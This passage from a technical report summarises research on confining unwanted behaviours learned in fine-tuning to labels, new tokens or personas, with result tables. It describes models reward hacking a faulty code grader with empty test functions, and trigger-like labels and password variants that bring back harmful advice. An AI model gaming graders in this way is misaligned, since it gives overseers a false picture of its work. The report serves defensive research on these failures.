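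The penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to their original values under the default prompt, but doesn't directly limit how they change under other prompts. The company with the playful persona would train the model on playful replies under the persona and penalise changes to its replies without a system prompt.

In the replay version, the developer collects the original model's replies under the default prompt before training and mixes them into the training data. This avoids running the original model alongside the new one.

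Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with "You are a helpful assistant." as the label. This label had confined behaviours very poorly under plain fine-tuning. Each cell in the table gives uptake, then average leakage under other prompts.

| Model and behaviour | Plain fine-tuning | With the penalty | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 61.0% / 4.5% | 62.7% / 4.0% |
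| Qwen3-4B, cheating on code | 69.0% / 69.5% | 74.2% / 10.7% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% | 64.7% / 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating on code | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 24.5% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

Leakage fell sharply in every case, and uptake barely declined. The default prompt was one of the test prompts, which makes the averages look slightly better, but they also cover more than a dozen other prompts.

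Llama still cheated under other prompts 24.5% of the time. Some of this may be ordinary error. By one definition in the paper, a program counts as cheating if it passes the visible test and fails the hidden ones, and a genuine but faulty attempt can do that too. Comparing this rate with the original model's on the same problems would show how much of it came from training.

The penalty also made the choice of label matter much less. In the harmful financial advice experiment, narrowness ranged from 8 to 39 points across the four labels under plain fine-tuning. With the penalty, it ranged from 57 to 65 points, and leakage was below 5%. So a label's distance from the default persona seems to matter mainly when nothing in training protects that persona.

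Protecting several prompts may be more effective than protecting one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* compares using a single helpful-assistant prompt on clean examples with using a variety of prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour. The varied prompts lowered average leakage more than the single prompt did. For one behaviour, writing in verse, the single prompt led to more leakage than putting the inoculation prompt on every example.

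The contrast examples, which use ordinary prompts, also need to contain only good replies. Mixing in some bad ones raised leakage substantially, while putting some good replies under the inoculation prompt had little effect on it. A company that is unsure whether a reply is playful should therefore leave it out of its contrast examples.

### Why reinforcement learning gave a different result

Zhao and colleagues also used the penalty in reinforcement learning, where it removed a behaviour altogether. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could define itself, so an empty function earned the same top reward as a correct solution. The training prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer.

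This version of the penalty reverses the comparison and uses replies that the current model writes under the default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta; s_{\text{tr}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim M_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta(\cdot\mid s_0,x,y)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid s_0,x,y)\big)\Big]$$

The reversed form is especially large when the model starts to favour something the original model almost never wrote, such as a newly discovered cheat. The table compares it with an ordinary KL penalty, which applies under the training prompt, and with inoculation prompting. The last two columns show averages over three other prompts, including one that forbids cheating.

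| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Cheating, programmer prompt | Accuracy, other prompts | Cheating, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 40.2% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% | 35.8% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 44.2% | 0% |

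The original model never cheated in this way, so it had to find the method while sampling replies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged cheating in all contexts, leaving few examples for the reward to reinforce. This fits the Price equation, in which a trait that rarely appears can spread very little. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples contain the behaviour even if the model would rarely produce it, so the penalty only limits where it appears. The explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to add some cheating replies under the programmer prompt and see whether the model then learned to cheat there.

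For a developer who wants the behaviour under the label, this result means the model has failed to learn it. If a company rewards playful replies under its persona, the penalty could prevent the persona from becoming playful at all, unless the persona's prompt already produces enough playful replies to reward.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on cheating. The test had 150 problems, so the 4-point advantage over the ordinary KL penalty is about six problems. Standard deviations across three runs reached 6 points. A lighter KL penalty might also have kept more of the gain. Inoculation prompting did badly here partly because the test counted the cheating itself, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues used it to stop cheating from causing broader misalignment.

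### Comparing defences against emergent misalignment

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can't rely on a label to contain harm, because customers choose their own data and prompts. At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Kaczér and colleagues presented a comparison of defences that such a company could build into training. The abstract lists four:

- a KL penalty on the training examples
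- a penalty on changes to the model's internal activity
- adding an "evil" direction to that activity during training and removing it afterwards
- mixing in ordinary examples

Adding the evil direction during training reduces the pressure on the model itself to become more evil. An inoculation prompt works similarly, but through words, and the full paper tests that method too.

The medical results described earlier come from one of the four datasets that Kaczér and colleagues used. The other three contained insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice. The table shows averages over all four datasets, and the selected ordinary examples again made up 5% of the data.

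| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Internal-activity penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Evil direction | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |

Using selected examples was the only method that nearly eliminated the broad harm and left the narrow behaviour intact. The KL penalty restrained both the harm and the narrow behaviour, as it had in the medical results. Persona-preserving regularization avoids this by applying its penalty under a different prompt. The inoculation prompt may have been a poor choice, since it called the model evil and malicious while the training replies were only subtly harmful.

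The defences also differed in how much they interfered with learning harmless tasks. One task taught the model algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. With plain fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three swapped versions, but with the KL penalty it scored at most 1%. The other defences had little effect. On questions in Faroese, the KL penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%, so it may mainly block tasks that contradict what the model already does.

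The evil direction did the most damage in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Training normally raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the direction added at its usual strength, accuracy fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting and mixing in ordinary examples did not reduce accuracy, and the KL penalty reduced it by 3 points.

Most of these scores again come from single runs, and the small set of general questions can't rule out a hidden trigger.

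### A new word as a label

Another approach is to use a label the model has never seen. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. They froze the model and trained only each new word's embedding, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer." Across seven simple behaviours, including flattery and very short replies, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples.

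Ordinary words partly reproduced the effect. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for a single-sentence answer, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never encountered the new word, but the same request cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. A new word in a frozen model can only trigger abilities the model already has, so it isn't surprising that existing words can trigger some of them too.

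Africa and Holmes tie an unwanted behaviour to a new word, in a method they call neologism inoculation prompting. Any user can type an English inoculation prompt, so their method replaces it with a token that no typed text can produce.

They first teach the frozen model what the token means, using about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one with the behaviour and one without. The model learns, for example, to say whether an answer contains the new word. If $e$ and $u$ are the lists of numbers with which the model reads and writes the word, training minimises

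$$\mathcal{L}(e,u) = -\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\big[\log p_{e,u}(a \mid q)\big] + \lambda\sum_{v\in\{e,u\}}\max\big(0,\|v\|-m\big)^2$$

where $q$ is a question, $a$ is its correct answer, and $m$ is the median length of the lists for existing words. The second term stops the new word from becoming unusually strong.

They then fine-tune the model on the bad replies with the new word as the whole system prompt. Half the training examples are clean replies under varied prompts. They delete the word before release.

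The method made the behaviour depend strongly on the word. Putting the word back into a finished model made its sports advice score more than 0.5 higher for danger than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table shows average results for three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, trained on bad advice about sports or finance. Leakage is the danger score under prompts that don't ask for bad advice. The last column shows harmful answers to general questions when a user types the English label or something close to it.

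| Label used in training | Leakage | Harmful answers under the English label |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English sentence, after training on the pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| New token, no training on the pairs | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, trained on the pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

The new word made the behaviour much harder to bring back deliberately, but the behaviour leaked into unlabelled prompts about as much as it did with the English sentence. The method also failed on some behaviours. When Africa and Holmes used it while training models to agree with users' wrong arithmetic, Qwen still agreed 27.4% of the time on prompts without a label, compared with 29.8% after training with no safeguard and 17.7% after training with an English label and clean examples. Inside the model, the new word was distinct enough from ordinary prompts, but the behaviour still spread to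 prompts that lacked it.

Leakage also varied with the word, though only slightly for bad advice, where training two more words for each model changed it by at most 0.017. When the task was to write code that only passes the visible test, leakage in Qwen ranged from 4% to 14% across four words trained in the same way, but varied by only about 1 point across fine-tuning seeds for one word. Africa and Holmes found no reliable way to pick a good word in advance.

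### Giving a word its meaning earlier

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a way to teach the new word before the model becomes a chat assistant. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave badly in a quarantine mode, named by a new token, and normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with system prompts placing it in that mode.

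Without the token in the prompt, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time and misaligned answers in broader tests 17% of the time. A model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the documents had rates of 49% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

The boundary was weak, however. The table shows what happened when the system prompt put the model in some other mode, in ordinary English.

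| System prompt | Risky advice | Misaligned answers in broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| ... in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| ... in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| ... in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts had this effect before the model learned to give risky advice. Part of the rise may come from the phrase "in ... mode", which also appeared in training. Testing a prompt about an unrelated mode would help separate the effect of this phrase from the effect of the words' meaning. The higher rate for "quarantine" suggests that meaning also matters.

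In a version trained with reinforcement learning, telling the model that it was *not* in the special mode worked badly. One run was harmful on both tests, another still gave risky advice but was less harmful on general questions, and the third was less harmful on both. None avoided harm altogether. The presence of the token seems to have mattered more than the sentence around it.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the document set from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens raised the rate of risky advice from 26% to 38%, and the same procedure did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well as this method overall in the supervised experiments.

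### Does a new label escape old associations?

A new word's embedding needs initial values. Africa and Holmes started theirs from the word "thing". When they skipped the training on pairs, typing "thing" brought the bad advice back in Qwen almost as strongly as the new word itself, raising danger by 0.47 compared with 0.52. Random starting values did not fully solve the problem, as typing the single letter "z" then raised Qwen's danger by 0.27. Starting from "dangerous" and training as usual gave Gemma a 23% rate of harmful answers under the English label, compared with 6% when the word started from "thing".

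Training on the pairs removed most of these links, and fine-tuning separated the word further from ordinary text. The researchers measured this separation by comparing the model's internal state under the new word with its states under about 1,040 typed prompts. They divided the distance from the new word to the nearest typed prompt by the typical distance between neighbouring typed prompts. Fine-tuning raised this ratio from 3.5 to 7.9 for Qwen, from 0.8 to 2.7 for Gemma and from 1.3 to 22.4 for OLMo. In Gemma and OLMo, the new word was about as isolated as an ordinary prompt before fine-tuning, which favours the training-data view.

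The models' own synonyms for the word mostly failed to bring back the behaviour. Qwen's included "risky" and "careless", and OLMo's included "entity" and "object", but none raised danger by more than 0.035 above the original model. Stronger attacks had more effect. The prompt "Give a reckless answer." raised OLMo's danger by 0.13, and prompts found by an automated search produced believable dangerous advice in up to 71% of Gemma's answers. Those prompts were open requests for bad advice, so they triggered the behaviour through its meaning rather than through the label.

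A new label can therefore avoid most associations with neighbouring words, but the behaviour still has associations of its own. Bad advice remains linked to recklessness whatever token the developer attaches to it. The quarantine token was also limited in another way, because the documents that gave it a meaning tied it to familiar ideas.

The playful company could use the method in reverse, keeping the token and inserting it whenever a user picks the persona. Users then couldn't trigger the full persona by typing "whimsical". But if playfulness leaks into replies with no label, a new token probably won't fix it, and the company would do better to protect the default persona or add contrast examples.

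### Testing how far a behaviour reaches

Whether a method appears to work can depend on the test prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a label that works only with a password. The researchers tried nine wrong passwords and three altered spellings, and even the most effective of these brought out much less of the behaviour than the correct password. When Africa and Holmes tested the same idea on other models, putting the password in square brackets or capital letters often brought out the behaviour, raising measured danger by up to 0.55 above the original model.

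A fair test therefore needs a grid with a row for each training label and a column for each kind of test prompt. The table lists possible columns for the playful persona, adapted from the prompts in these two studies.

| Test prompt | Example | Intended reply |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label | The persona's full description | Playful |
| Paraphrase | "You are a fun-loving helper." | Decide before testing |
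| Near miss | The description with "playful" changed to "patient" | Ordinary |
| Negation | "You are not a playful assistant." | Ordinary |
| Shared word | "You help schools design playful classrooms." | Ordinary |
| Unrelated persona | "You are a tax adviser." | Ordinary |
| Label absent | No system prompt, and the software's default prompt | Ordinary |
| Direct request | "Please make this funny." | Playful, but reported separately |

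The rows should use the same replies under several labels, such as the persona's name, an arbitrary code and the default prompt. Otherwise a tester can't tell whether a result is due to the label or the behaviour. There should also be a row for the original model. At least some kinds of test prompt should be left out of the contrast examples, as in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, because success on familiar prompts may not extend to new ones.

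Each row needs several fine-tuning seeds, and a label with a trained embedding also needs several versions of the word. Testers should report the worst column as well as the average. They should also report each run separately, because an average of the three runs with the negated quarantine prompt, for example, would not represent any of them.

A test that finds no leakage can only rule out rates above a limit set by the number of replies. A behaviour with a true rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of never appearing in $n$ independent replies. Setting this chance to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. A column with no playful replies out of 100 is therefore compatible with 3% leakage, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000 replies. Testing four labels with three seeds each on eight kinds of prompt, at 3,000 replies per cell, would take 288,000 replies. A company could first collect a few hundred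 replies per cell to find the columns where the behaviour leaks, then use its remaining replies on those columns.
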